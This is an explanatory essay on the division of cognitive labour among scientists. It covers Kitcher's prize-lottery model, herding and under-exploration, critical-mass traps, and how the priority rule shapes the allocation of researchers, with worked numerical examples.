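# Herding and under-exploration among credit-seeking scientists

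## Why might the pursuit of credit be expected to spread scientists across methods?

The division of cognitive labour is the way a scientific community spreads its members over rival approaches to the same problem. Philosophers and economists study it because a community of able and honest people can still have too many working on one approach and too few, or none, on another. No central office assigns most scientists to their approaches, so the division results from many separate choices. Those choices depend partly on what scientists hope to gain, including credit, which means recognition from other scientists for a contribution, and the jobs, grants and prizes that follow from it. The modern debate began with the suggestion that a desire for credit might divide research labour better than a pure love of truth would.

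### The very important molecule

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) introduced the problem with a fable in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. A community of chemists wants to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, which means taking X-ray photographs to rule out possible bonding patterns, or they can guess and build toy models. Everybody agrees that a single chemist has a better chance with crystallography. The chemists are all rational, so they all choose crystallography, and they never find the structure because only model-building could have revealed it.

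The chemists in the fable all judged the odds correctly, but they were badly distributed across the methods. Moving a few of them to model-building would have set crystallography back only slightly, and it would have given the community another way to succeed if crystallography failed.

A method, in this literature, is one of several rival approaches to the same problem, and can be a whole research programme. A method's return function gives its probability of success for each number of scientists who might work on it. Kitcher assumes that this probability is zero when nobody works on the method, rises as people join, and levels off at a ceiling that depends on the method's own prospects. It may rise fastest at the start, or it may stay low until enough people have joined. (He credits the philosopher Stephen Stich with spotting an exception, which is that extra observers can spoil a study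 of easily disturbed animals.) Because the function levels off, the hundredth crystallographer may add almost nothing to the chance of success, while the first model-builder adds something.

The community optimum is the distribution of scientists over methods that gives the community its best chance of success. In Kitcher's analysis, the case for dividing scientists among methods is stronger when the workforce is large, when extra workers quickly improve a method's chance of success, and when the rival methods have similar prospects. A small community with one clearly superior method may do best to put everyone on it. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, describes an older dispute between Thomas Kuhn, whom he reads as holding that a field needs a single shared framework to make real progress, and Imre Lakatos, who wanted rival programmes to start competing as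 soon as possible. On Kitcher's account, either could be right, depending on the case.

Everyone in a field using the same method is not by itself evidence of a fault. Herding, or crowding, means that more scientists work on a method than is best for the community. Under-exploration means that uncertain or unpopular methods are tested less than is best for the community. The neglected method is often a long shot, which has a low estimated chance of success but may still deserve some effort.

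### Why a prize seeker leaves the crowd

A community may know the best distribution of scientists across methods and still fail to adopt it, even if its members have high-minded motives. Suppose a chemist wants only to use the method that finds the answer. If she ignores her colleagues, she will pick crystallography, which has the better odds for a lone worker. If she takes them into account, crystallography may look even better, since a method is more likely to succeed when many people work on it. One could define a rational scientist as someone who always chooses what is best for the community, but Kitcher thinks this just defines the problem away, and he doubts that real people are so altruistic.

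He then imagines a neighbouring country whose chemists are ruthless egoists. They work on the molecule because whoever discovers its structure will win a coveted prize. Suppose that if a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to win. A chemist's chance of winning the prize is then the chance that the group using the same method succeeds, divided by the size of that group.

Suppose a hundred chemists use crystallography and together have an 80 per cent chance of finding the structure, so that each has a 0.8 per cent chance of winning the prize. Suppose also that one chemist building models alone would have a 2 per cent chance of finding it. A crystallographer who only wants to be using the successful method should stay, because 80 is more than 2, but one who wants the prize should switch to building models, because that more than doubles her chance of winning. If the return function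 for crystallography has already levelled off, her switch also benefits the community, because the remaining ninety-nine are almost as likely to succeed as the hundred were and somebody is now trying the alternative.

As more chemists switch to model-building, they must share the chance of winning the prize among more people, so switching becomes less attractive. They stop switching at an equilibrium, where no scientist would gain by changing method alone. Kitcher acknowledges a debt to R. A. Fisher's explanation of sex ratios, in which the rarer sex has more offspring per head but loses this advantage as it becomes common. The chemists' equilibrium is near the community optimum for some return functions but not for others.

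The prize in the fable stands in for the priority rule, the convention that the first to make a discovery gets all or nearly all of the credit. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, describes the rule as rewarding the first discoverers at the expense of everyone else working towards the same goal, however close the others were, and defends it as a way to allocate research effort. The rule rewards achievement, not effort or talent, and counts only the first discovery as an achievement. Kitcher does not discuss the rule explicitly, as Strevens (2013) points out in *Herding and the quest for credit*, but a prize that goes to one discoverer is close to it.

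Real credit is less lopsided than a strict winner-take-all rule would make it, at least in the field where it has been measured best. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, looked at structural biology, the study of the shapes of large biological molecules. Scientists in this field deposit their structures in a shared database, which keeps them hidden for some months until about the time of publication. This let Hill and Stein find teams that had finished work on the same molecule without seeing each other's results. They identified 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. The losing papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than they would have had as winners, and 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations.

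The 822 structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein expected worse than the data show. They predicted a citation penalty of 59 per cent, and they put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27 per cent, against about 3 per cent in the data. People choose methods based on what they expect, so the incentive to avoid crowded methods could be stronger than the actual rewards suggest. The study does not show that scientists change methods in response, since the teams in its main sample had already finished their work. It does suggest a qualification to the lottery argument, which treats the credit for a discovery as a fixed sum that more workers must share. If the runners-up earn additional credit of their own, a crowded method is more attractive than that argument implies.

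### The invisible hand

The lottery argument leads to the claim that selfish choices can produce a good allocation of effort across science without a planner. Philosophers call this an invisible-hand argument, after Adam Smith's account of markets. In the general form that Uygun Tunc and Pritchard give in *Can economic approaches to science do away with epistemic virtue?*, a decentralised process produces a result that none of the participants intended. In science, the participants seek credit, and knowledge grows as a by-product.

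The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi proposed a version of the idea before Kitcher. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he compared research to a giant jigsaw puzzle that many helpers must finish quickly. Dividing the pieces among helpers in separate rooms would fail, because few of the pieces in any one room would fit together. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another, so that each can respond as soon as somebody else fits a piece. Polanyi thought that putting them under a single authority would make the group no more effective than the person in charge.

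Polanyi, though, thought that scientists respond to each other's published results and that professional standards, not self-interest, motivate them. He also made a stronger claim than Kitcher does, that independent scientists adjusting to one another organise research as efficiently as possible. His jigsaw analogy makes this look easier than it is, because everyone can see at once whether a piece fits, whereas a chemist may work on a method for years before learning whether it was any good. Polanyi conceded that scientific opinion is sometimes mistaken and that original, unorthodox work can suffer as a result, but he accepted this as necessary to keep out cranks.

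Kitcher argues that credit seekers do better than truth seekers under some conditions, but he warns against reading this as praise for science in its current form. People built its institutions long ago for other purposes, so it would be very surprising if they were the best available.

The egoists also have to know roughly how likely each method is to succeed and how many people are working on it. Kitcher replies that this idealises an ordinary ability, since working scientists often sense that a method has too many or too few people on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg find the assumption unrealistic, because each scientist sees only part of the research landscape and different scientists see different parts. Such ignorance might even help scientists spread out. Viola cites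 Alvin Goldman's point that scientists who disagree about which method is best will spread themselves across methods even if none of them cares about credit. A healthy spread of effort in a field is therefore only weak evidence that credit produced it.

Uygun Tunc and Pritchard instead object that defenders of the invisible hand look only at science at its most successful. They point out that the same reward system also accompanies findings that other laboratories cannot reproduce and many poor methodological practices. Their objection is mostly about how well scientists do their work rather than which method they choose, so it does not refute the lottery argument. But it does mean that we cannot simply infer from the success of science that its incentives are sound.

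### Believing a theory and working on it

The puzzle about the chemists may seem to rest on a confusion between believing a theory, which means taking it to be true, and pursuing it, which means spending time developing and testing it. Someone can expect a theory to fail and still think it worth a year's work. Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* traces this distinction to the philosopher Larry Laudan, who in 1977 separated the context in which scientists accept theories from the context in which they pursue them.

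The community has to care about how scientists divide their work among theories, because that work produces new evidence. If every chemist believes the same theory but a tenth of them keep working on its rival, the community will find out whether the rival can overcome its difficulties. It would learn nothing more about the rival if everyone agreed on its faults and nobody worked on it.

Kitcher illustrates the danger with the phlogiston theory, which held that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. Almost every chemist in Europe favoured it in 1774, but it had been abandoned by 1804. He imagines that the evidence favoured phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 just before noon on 23 April 1787, and that an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier then reversed the figures. If every chemist worked on whichever theory had the better support, the whole profession would change sides as soon as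 they heard the result, even though the difference was far too small to justify abandoning either theory. In fact, Joseph Priestley and a few others kept trying to save phlogiston into the 1790s. Kuhn thought Priestley was probably unreasonable to persist so long, but Kitcher thinks the community was well served by having someone try every remaining way to save the theory.

Kitcher's other case is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no available force could move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory anyway, and Kitcher thinks this was better than if they had given up too. He defends the minority in both cases, even though geologists now accept that continents move and chemists never returned to the phlogiston theory, so his argument cannot depend on the minority turning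 out to be right.

The distinction between belief and pursuit does not by itself explain why a scientist would pursue the weaker theory. As Kitcher points out, a scientist who wants true beliefs would seem to have reason to pursue the better-supported theory as well as believe it, since work on a false theory is likely to lead to more false beliefs. She has a reason to pursue the weaker theory only when she considers what her colleagues are doing. Credit can supply that reason, because it makes the number of people already working on a theory matter to her.

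### Three complaints that share a name

Critics of how scientists distribute their effort often conflate three complaints. One is that a single favoured research programme ends up with well over the optimal number of researchers, which *Herding and the quest for credit* calls herding. Strevens treats herding as a departure from what the priority rule does when all goes well, which is to draw researchers towards promising new ideas and away from fashionable ones that already have too many people working on them.

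Another complaint is that risky methods get too little testing. In *Modeling herding behavior and its risks*, published in the same journal issue as Strevens's paper, Weisberg (2013) also uses the word "herding", but he connects it with scientists' reluctance to take research risks. Crowding and risk avoidance can occur separately. A field might divide its people sensibly among four safe methods and never try a risky fifth, or it might give risky methods all the attention they deserve but put too many people on one of two solid methods and too few on the other. A crowded method can also be a risky one, since speculative ideas can become fashionable.

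The remaining complaint is that a community may start with a good spread of effort but agree too soon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Kevin Zollman in which simulated scientists who all hear each other's results sometimes settle permanently on the wrong hypothesis, while groups with fewer connections take longer and are right more often. In Zollman's real example, researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause peptic ulcers and blamed excess acid, until a new staining method showed the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. Later modellers found that the advantage of sparse communication almost disappears in larger groups, or when one hypothesis is clearly better than the other, so the ulcer case illustrates the danger but doesn't show how common it is.

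None of these failures requires fraud or stupidity. Kitcher's crystallographers were honest and right about the odds. *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman, 2016) uses computer simulation to challenge the presumption that scientists do best when institutions leave them alone. It finds an inefficiency that arises when nobody interferes with their choices.

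## When do credit seekers crowd onto one method in Kitcher's model?

The prize lottery gives scientists a reason to leave a crowded method, but it does not ensure that the right number leave. That depends on how a method's chance of success changes as more people work on it, which Kitcher calls its return function. He considers two kinds. If the first people to join a method improve its chances the most, credit seekers crowd the favourite mildly. If a method makes little progress until it has a critical mass of workers, they may divide themselves perfectly or all work on the same method, depending on where they start.

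In both cases, n of the N scientists work on method I, the favourite, and the other N − n work on method II. Every scientist knows the return functions and how many people are working on each method. At most one method can succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances, p₁(n) + p₂(N − n), where p₁(n) is the chance that method I succeeds with n people working on it.

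### Diminishing returns

The simpler return function is

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

The pᵢ on the right-hand side is a fixed number, the ceiling on the method's chance of success, and k measures how quickly the chance approaches that ceiling as people join. Each newcomer adds less than the one before. If k is 0.1, one person brings the chance to about a tenth of the ceiling, ten people bring it to 63 per cent and fifty to more than 99 per cent.

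To find the optimum, compare what one more person would add to each method. On method I that is roughly p₁ke^(−kn), and on method II it is p₂ke^(−k(N−n)). As long as one of these is larger, the community gains by moving somebody to that method, so at the optimum they must be equal. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k

The best division puts (ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k more people on the favourite than an even split would. This number depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the ceilings, so it stays small even when one method is much more promising, and it doesn't grow with the size of the community. Everybody should work on the favourite only if ln p₁ − ln p₂ is at least kN.

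A credit seeker makes a different calculation. Her chance of the prize on method I is p₁(n)/n, and if she switched it would be p₂(N − n + 1)/(N − n + 1), where the extra 1 is herself. Kitcher calls a distribution stable downward if nobody on method I would gain by leaving it, and stable upward if nobody on method II would gain by joining method I. A distribution that is stable in both directions is an equilibrium. When both methods are close to their ceilings, the individual chances are about p₁/n and p₂/(N − n), and these are equal at

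n = p₁N/(p₁ + p₂)

So credit seekers spread themselves roughly in proportion to the ceilings, whereas the optimum is close to an even split.

Suppose there are a hundred chemists, k is 0.1, and the ceilings are 0.6 for crystallography and 0.2 for model-building. The formula for the optimum gives 55.5 crystallographers, and in practice 55 and 56 do equally well. The proportional rule puts 75 credit seekers on crystallography. The exact equilibrium is 77, because a group of about two dozen model-builders falls slightly short of its method's ceiling, which makes model-building a little less attractive than it would be at the ceiling.

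| Crystallographers / model-builders | Each crystallographer's chance of the prize | Each model-builder's chance of the prize | Community's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 (all follow the favourite) | 0.0060 | 0.0190 for the first to switch | 0.600 |
| 77 / 23 (credit seekers) | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.780 |
| 55 / 45 (community optimum) | 0.0109 | 0.0044 | 0.795 |

If everybody starts on crystallography, the first chemist to leave more than triples her chance of the prize, and others follow until 23 have left. Their leaving raises the community's chance of success by 18 percentage points, out of a possible 19.5, compared with everyone staying. The credit seekers are still herding, since crystallography has 22 more people than is best for the community, but this surplus lowers the chance of success by only about one and a half points.

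### Average gains and marginal gains

The surplus arises because credit seekers choose a method by its average return per person, while the community benefits from the marginal return, which is what one more person adds. At the equilibrium of 77, the last crystallographer raises her method's chance of success by about 0.00003. If she became the twenty-fourth model-builder, she would raise that method's chance by 0.0019, more than sixty times as much. But her own chance of the prize would fall from 0.0078 to 0.0076, so she stays. She takes almost all of her chance as a crystallographer from the other 76, who would have found the structure nearly as often without her.

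With diminishing returns, the average return is higher than the marginal return, and the gap is widest for the method closest to levelling off. So when the average returns are equal, the favourite has the lower marginal return and too many people. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) describes the same choice as a tension between the total reward, which grows as more people adopt a theory, and each person's share, which shrinks.

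A large surplus can cause only a small loss. In a community of 200 chemists with the same return functions, the optimum is about 105 crystallographers, but credit seekers settle at 151. The surplus has doubled to 46, yet the loss is only about 0.15 percentage points, because the 49 remaining chemists are enough to bring model-building almost to its ceiling.

Credit seekers in small communities all choose the same method. With 20 chemists, the optimum has 15 or 16 of them on crystallography, yet all 20 stay there, since each has a 0.026 chance of the prize and a lone model-builder would have 0.019. The community's chance of success is therefore 0.52 instead of 0.54. Dividing the labour would help any community of 12 or more, but no credit seeker leaves crystallography until there are 30 chemists. The proportional rule fails here because it depends on both methods being near their maximum chance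 of success. Kitcher states this condition in a note, requiring e^(−kp₂N/(p₁+p₂)) to be much smaller than 1. It is 0.08 for the hundred chemists and 0.61 for the twenty.

Computer scientists have since put limits on this kind of loss. In *Designing Incentives in Online Collaborative Environments*, Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović (2012) study people who divide their effort among several projects and share the value each project produces. Their main application is question-and-answer websites, but they also consider credit for scientific papers. People concentrate on particular projects more than is best for the group when their efforts can substitute for one another. *Incentives and Efficiency in Uncertain Collaborative Environments* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović 2013) proves that, with diminishing returns, every equilibrium still achieves at least half of the best possible total if each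 person receives at least her marginal contribution. The prize lottery meets this condition because it gives each person the average. The guarantee rises to almost 95 per cent when returns grow as a fixed power of total effort, such as its square root, and rewards are proportional to each person's contribution. Kitcher's exponential curve does not belong to that family, but the hundred chemists still achieve 98 per cent of the optimum.

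The weaker guarantee of one half still allows serious neglect when there are many long shots. For example, ten chemists might choose among ten methods, each of which needs only one person to reach its maximum chance of success. That chance is 0.5 for the favourite and 0.049 for each of the other nine. Even when all ten chemists work on the favourite, each has a 0.05 chance of the prize, which is more than the 0.049 from switching, so nobody leaves. The community then succeeds with probability 0.5. With one chemist on each method, it would succeed with probability 0.94, because the nine long shots add little individually but about 0.44 together.

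In *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, Kleinberg and Oren (2022) show that dividing credit equally among those who succeed is generally not optimal, but that some deliberately unequal divisions would be.

### Methods that need a critical mass

Many methods do not give their best returns to the first person who tries them. Somebody may have to build an instrument, or several people with different skills may have to work together before anything happens. Kitcher represents this with an S-shaped curve borrowed from the study of population growth:

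pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(3n² − 2n³/kN)/(k²N²) for n up to kN, and pᵢ(n) = pᵢ after that

The letter k now stands for the fraction of the community that a method needs to reach its ceiling, so a full team has kN members. A smaller k means a more responsive method. Half a full team brings a method to half its ceiling, but a tenth of a full team brings it to less than 3 per cent.

If k is below one half, the community has enough people to give both methods a full team, and any distribution that does so is optimal. If k is between one half and one, dividing the community can still be the better choice. With 50 scientists, a full team of 30, and ceilings of 0.5 and 0.4, the best split is 26 and 24, which leaves both methods short of a full team but gives a 0.83 chance of success. If k is one or more, the community should put everybody on the better method, so a rival method with no followers is not a sign of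 herding.

Now suppose a full team is 20, again with 50 scientists and ceilings of 0.5 and 0.4. Any split with at least 20 people on each method gives the community a 0.9 chance of success. The proportional rule puts about 28 on method I and 22 on method II. Credit seekers who reach this split will stay there, because none of them gains by switching. A scientist on method I has a 0.0179 chance of the prize and would have 0.0174 if she switched, while one on method II has 0.0182 and would have 0.0172. The community cannot do better than this split, since both methods have all the people they can use.

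But they may never reach it. If all 50 start on method I, each has a 0.01 chance of the prize. A lone deserter would have

0.4 × (3/400 − 2/8,000) = 0.0029

so nobody leaves, and the community's chance of success stays at 0.5. Everyone could see that two full teams would be better, for the community and for each member, and still have no reason to go first.

In Kitcher's model, each equilibrium has a zone of attraction, which is the set of starting points from which individual moves lead to it. An equilibrium is attainable if its zone contains every possible starting point. The equilibrium of the hundred chemists is attainable, but the split of 28 and 22 is not. If three or fewer scientists use method II, they drift back to method I. If five or more use it, others join them until there are 22. If exactly four use it, the outcome depends on who moves first, because one of the four would gain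 slightly by going back and an outsider would gain by joining.

Scientists can also get stuck on the inferior method. If all 50 start on method II, each has a 0.008 chance of the prize, and anyone who switched alone would have only 0.0036. They could even stay on a much worse method, because with the same team sizes, a lone scientist leaves only when the rival's ceiling is about 2.8 times as high as the current method's. All 50 could therefore stay on a method with a ceiling of 0.2 when the rival's is 0.5, and succeed with probability 0.2 instead of 0.7. That is well below half of 0.7, the minimum that diminishing returns would guarantee. In the more general game of Bachrach and colleagues, the loss can even grow in proportion to the number of participants if a project produces nothing unless all of them contribute. People in that game tend to end up on solo projects, whereas Kitcher's scientists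 stay together on one method, but in both cases a joint effort fails to start because no individual can start it alone.

The economists Brock and Durlauf reached a related conclusion using a model in which a theory becomes more attractive as more scientists adopt it. According to *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor*, they found that the effect of new evidence depends on how many people already follow each theory, and that a community can get stuck on an inferior theory. In the example of the 50 scientists, if all of them were still using method I, none would switch in response to evidence that raised method II's ceiling from 0.4 to 0.5.

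Kitcher's conclusion that large communities are the ones at risk follows from treating a full team as a fixed fraction, k, of the community. With k at 0.4, a community of ten needs only four people for a full team. A lone deserter then has a 0.0625 chance of the prize, against 0.05 for staying, and the trap disappears. If a full team instead remains at 20 however large the community becomes, growth removes the trap. The reward for staying shrinks as more people share method I, and once 173 people share it, a lone deserter does better by leaving, with a 0.0029 chance of the prize. Kitcher adds that the trouble is more exactly with communities for which kN, the size of a full team, is too big. The danger is therefore greatest for methods that need big teams in fields too small for crowding to make the favoured method unrewarding.

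Kitcher uses the same S-shaped curve when he returns to rival theories such as phlogiston and the new chemistry. Here the scientists want to be remembered as early champions of the winning theory, and they divide between the theories in proportion to the probability that each is true. If those probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, a hundred chemists would split into 51 and 49 instead of all changing sides after one experiment. However, he assumes the community is already divided, with a full team on each theory, so his argument explains how two established theories can coexist but not how a new one finds its first supporters.

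### Laboratories that move together

A group can escape the trap if its members switch methods at the same time. Kitcher imagines a community of laboratories, each with a director who decides what everyone there works on. When a director changes method, the graduate students do too.

For the 50 scientists on method I, a laboratory of three would not move, since each member would have a 0.0081 chance of the prize instead of 0.01. In a laboratory of four, each would have 0.0104. In a laboratory of five, each would have

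0.4 × (75/400 − 250/8,000)/5 = 0.0125

which is a clear improvement. After five have moved, the director no longer needs any authority to keep them there, because a member who went back alone would have only 0.0109. The next person to join them raises her chance from 0.0111 to 0.0144, and others keep coming until the community reaches 28 and 22. One director looking after the interests of five people has raised the community's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9.

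A director would need more authority than this to keep a laboratory on some rival methods. If method II's ceiling were 0.2, a laboratory of 15 would gain by moving to it together, from 0.01 to 0.0113 for each member. But any one member could then get 0.0139 by returning to method I. The laboratory would stay on method II only if its director could hold people to the decision, and few outsiders would want to join. The community would still benefit, since its chance of success would rise from 0.5 to 0.67. Cases like this give the strongest support to Kitcher's conclusion that science may need some local autocracy.

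Being able to switch methods together does not reduce the milder crowding that comes from diminishing returns. Bachrach and colleagues cite a theorem by Holzman and others which implies that no group can benefit by leaving an equilibrium together if each person's share always falls as a project gains members. If five of the 77 crystallographers became model-builders, each of the five would have a 0.0067 chance of the prize instead of 0.0078. A director, or a funder who pays for a whole team at once, can supply the critical mass that a method lacks, but would have to act against the team's interests to correct crowding from diminishing returns.

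### What happens when scientists do not know the odds

All these results assume that scientists know how many people work on each method. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) tests what happens when they do not. Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects with the same ceiling and reward, one of which needed more people to reach its ceiling. They placed the scientists at random on a surface where distance represents difficulty of communication, and let each one see only the colleagues within a certain radius. Each scientist received her marginal contribution instead of entering Kitcher's lottery. Strevens discusses this reward scheme, which leads fully informed scientists close to the optimum.

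With a vision radius of about 24 units, all the scientists could see each other, and most worked on the harder project, as they should have. At 12 units or less, a majority worked on the easier one. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder project, because each scientist saw only a few people on the easy project, thought it was uncrowded, and joined it.

The same mistake would undo the benefits of credit in Kitcher's lottery. Suppose each of the hundred chemists sees only 19 colleagues and thinks the 20 of them are the whole profession. Each then reasons like a member of the community of 20, in which nobody should leave crystallography. All hundred therefore choose crystallography, and the community's chance of success falls from 0.78 to 0.60.

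This mistake is crude, though, because a real chemist knows there are people she has not met. She could treat the colleagues she sees as a sample. Muldoon and Weisberg reply that the sample would be biased, since people mostly talk to others with similar interests, and that she would still not know how many scientists there are in total. Their reply shows that estimates will often be wrong, but not that they will always be too low, and the crowding in their simulation is caused by underestimates.

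Scientists must also know the return functions, and Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that a community can know them. They argue that a method's assumptions are either sound or not, so a probability of 0.25 can only express how much people are willing to bet on the method, and people need not all make the same bet. When they gave the simulated scientists different estimates of how easy each project was, correct on average, between 1 and 7 per cent ended up on the wrong project, depending on how far the estimates varied. With 500 scientists, too many worked on the easier project. With 50 scientists and a bigger difference between the projects, too many worked on the harder one, and about 17 per cent were misplaced. A community therefore cannot rely on disagreement to distribute its scientists well. Disagreement did improve the distribution when the scientists could also see very few colleagues, but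 only because the errors caused by disagreement and by limited visibility partly cancelled.

An error that everyone shares can do more harm than disagreement. Suppose the hundred chemists all believe that model-building has a ceiling of 0.1, when it is really 0.2. Credit seekers respond in proportion to what they believe, so 91 of them choose crystallography and the true chance of success drops to 0.72. A planner with the same false belief would only raise the number of crystallographers from about 55 to 59, because the ceilings enter her formula only as logarithms, and the true chance of success would remain at 0.795. The problem starts with the false belief, but competition for credit makes that belief much more harmful.

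### If both methods can work

The assumption that at most one method can succeed affects how much the community gains by dividing scientists more than it affects where they go. Kitcher says that he adopts it only to simplify the algebra, and that dropping it leads to similar conclusions. In the examples, the direction of the results stays the same without it, but the sizes change. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, and each is equally likely to succeed first when both succeed, the optimum for the hundred chemists is 59 crystallographers, with a 0.677 chance of success. Credit seekers settle at 83, with a 0.665 chance, and putting everyone on crystallography would still give 0.60. Credit again recovers most of the possible gain, but that gain is now less than 8 percentage points instead of 19.5, because a second method is less valuable when it may only repeat a success.

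The critical-mass trap becomes a little harder to escape. Dividing the 50 scientists into two full teams would give a 0.7 chance of success instead of 0.9, and a small breakaway group would sometimes solve the problem after someone using method I had already done so. In a laboratory of five, each member would have a 0.0094 chance of the prize, which is less than the 0.01 they already have. They would need a laboratory of six for the move to be worthwhile.

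## Does rewarding the first discoverer prevent crowding or cause it?

Kitcher took the prize in his fable as given, and Strevens asked whether a different one would divide the labour better. Strevens treats every scheme for rewarding scientists as a way of allocating them among research programmes, and argues that rewarding only the first discoverer works especially well when a second discovery of the same thing adds little. But the same rule can draw more scientists to a method that already has enough of them. Whether it does depends largely on how the winners share credit and how much a second success adds.

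### Strevens's case for the priority rule

A chemist rewarded for hard work or talent would receive the same credit for her effort whichever method she used, so she would have no credit to gain by leaving a crowded one. The priority rule may still look harmful compared with such a scheme, as Rubin and Schneider (2021) acknowledge in their account of Strevens's argument in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*.

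According to Romero's *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017), Strevens compares the priority rule with a scheme that would reward every group according to what it can expect to achieve, whether or not it succeeds first. Both would spread scientists out, but the priority rule leads more of them to choose the method with the better prospects, because coming second brings no reward. Strevens thinks this makes the priority rule more efficient.

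His argument starts from an easier case, in which scientists choose among separate problems. *The credit incentive to be a maverick* (Heesen 2019) lists three conditions for this case: solving any one problem is valuable whatever happens to the others, more workers improve the chance of solving it, and each newcomer improves that chance by less than the one before. If scientists then receive credit in proportion to the expected impact of their contributions, each works where she adds most, and the community as a whole does best.

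When two methods could lead to the same discovery, a second success adds nothing. If the methods succeed independently, with chances s₁ and s₂, the community wants to maximise the chance that at least one succeeds, which is s₁ + s₂ − s₁s₂. A newcomer to the weaker method helps only when the stronger one fails, which may be rare. The best division of scientists therefore puts more of them on the stronger method than it would if the methods solved separate problems.

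Rubin and Schneider use a pair of return functions that show the size of this effect. If n of 100 scientists work on the strong method, it succeeds with probability n/(n + 10), and if the other m work on the weak method, it succeeds with probability m/(m + 50). The best split is 70 on the strong method and 30 on the weak one, which gives a 92.2 per cent chance of at least one success. If the methods solved separate problems of equal value, the best split would be 39 and 61.

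How credit seekers divide themselves between methods depends on how a successful group shares its credit. According to Rubin and Schneider, Strevens assumes that each rewarded programme receives a fixed amount of prestige, which its workers divide according to their contributions. "Contribution" could mean each worker's marginal contribution. But if the workers are interchangeable and the prize is fixed, sharing it according to contribution gives everyone an equal share, as in Kitcher's lottery. The table gives the equilibrium in each case, assuming that when both methods succeed, each is equally likely to be first.

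| How scientists earn credit | Strong method / weak method | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution, every success pays | 39 / 61 | 90.8% |
| Marginal contribution, only the first success pays | 43 / 57 | 91.2% |
| Equal shares, every success pays | 70 / 30 | 92.2% |
| Equal shares, only the first success pays | 90 / 10 | 91.7% |

The priority rule moves people to the strong method under both ways of sharing, as Strevens claimed. This helps when scientists receive their marginal contributions, because the strong method would otherwise have too few people. It does harm when they receive equal shares, because credit seekers then respond to average gains, which already favour the strong method. With these return functions, the two biases cancel exactly when every success earns credit, so adding the priority rule puts 20 too many people on the strong method. The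 community does only about half a percentage point worse as a result. The rule can therefore cause herding and still come close to the best result, which is all Strevens claims for it.

The split also depends on the methods' relative speed. If the strong method would be first in 92 per cent of cases where both succeed, the priority rule with marginal credit would lead exactly 70 people to choose it and 30 to choose the other. If it would always be first, 82 would choose it.

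A milder penalty for coming second would reduce the crowding. If a second success earned 21 per cent less credit than a first, in line with the citation penalty in structural biology, the equal-share equilibrium in this example would be 72 and 28, almost the optimum. Scientists who expected to lose 59 per cent, as the surveyed biologists did, would settle at 78 and 22. These figures are rough because citations are only one part of credit, but they suggest that fear of losing a race could cause more crowding than the actual penalty would.

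### How much a second success is worth

Strevens's argument depends on what Romero calls the "winner-contributes-all" assumption, that the first discovery brings all the benefit and the second brings none. *Herding and the quest for credit* gives an intermediate case: two cures for the same disease may help partly different patients, so having both does more good than having either one, but less than the sum of their separate benefits. In the worked example, if a second success were worth half as much as the first, the best split would be 43 and 57. A community with 70 people on the strong method would then be herding, though 70 is the right number if a second success is worthless.

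The assumption also fails when the first discovery is wrong. Romero notes that scientists establish priority by publishing, and that referees of experimental papers do not repeat the experiments. He cites a large project in psychology in which only about 39 per cent of published findings held up when other researchers repeated the work. The biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark studies in preclinical cancer research and succeeded with 11 per cent. The papers that failed had received about as many citations as the ones that held up. In fields like these, a second team that reaches the same answer shows that the answer can be trusted, but it gets little or no credit under the priority rule. Romero is mainly concerned that scientists neglect to repeat earlier experiments, but the same reasoning applies to rival methods, since agreement between two methods is also a check on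 the result.

The similarity of the methods also matters. Dasgupta and Maskin argue in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) that society should generally support several projects on any problem worth pursuing, because nobody knows which will work, unless concentrating effort brings increasing returns. They add that scientists of similar ability who pursue similar projects will often succeed together. Such projects will presumably often fail together as well, so spreading people among them gives little protection. The worked example assumes that the methods succeed or fail independently. If the weak method could succeed only when the strong one did, the best split would be 100 and 0, and crowding onto the strong method would not be a mistake.

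### How the rule can fail

Strevens's 2013 paper examines how the priority rule might fall short of its promise. He measures herding against the choices of an imagined Superintendent, who distributes scientists among programmes in the interests of the whole community, using a best guess about the programmes' return functions. (A more exact version of the Superintendent would consider a range of possible return functions, each with a probability.) A community is herding if it puts many more scientists on a programme than the Superintendent would have done on the evidence available. Because the Superintendent also has to guess, the later failure of a popular programme is not enough to show that the community was herding.

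No real funder has this much power. Strevens notes that the US National Science Foundation sponsors work in areas it considers neglected, and that grant money affects where young researchers can find jobs. But he considers the foundation's influence minuscule compared with the Superintendent's. The distribution of scientists therefore depends mostly on their own choices, which can be biased.

Strevens considers several possible causes of herding. In one, a programme he calls "predictive" attracts a larger share of scientists than its intrinsic merits warrant. A braking effect may reduce this herding but cannot eliminate it.

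The equal-share example shows how sharing credit can limit a bias without correcting it. Suppose every success earns credit, so that credit seekers would normally settle at the optimum of 70 on the strong method and 30 on the other. Then suppose colleagues give 50% more credit for a success with the strong method, although the discovery is worth the same to society either way. More people join the strong method, which shrinks everyone's share, until joining is no longer worthwhile at 86 and 14. That is 16 too many people on the strong method, but without the shrinking shares all 100 would have joined it.

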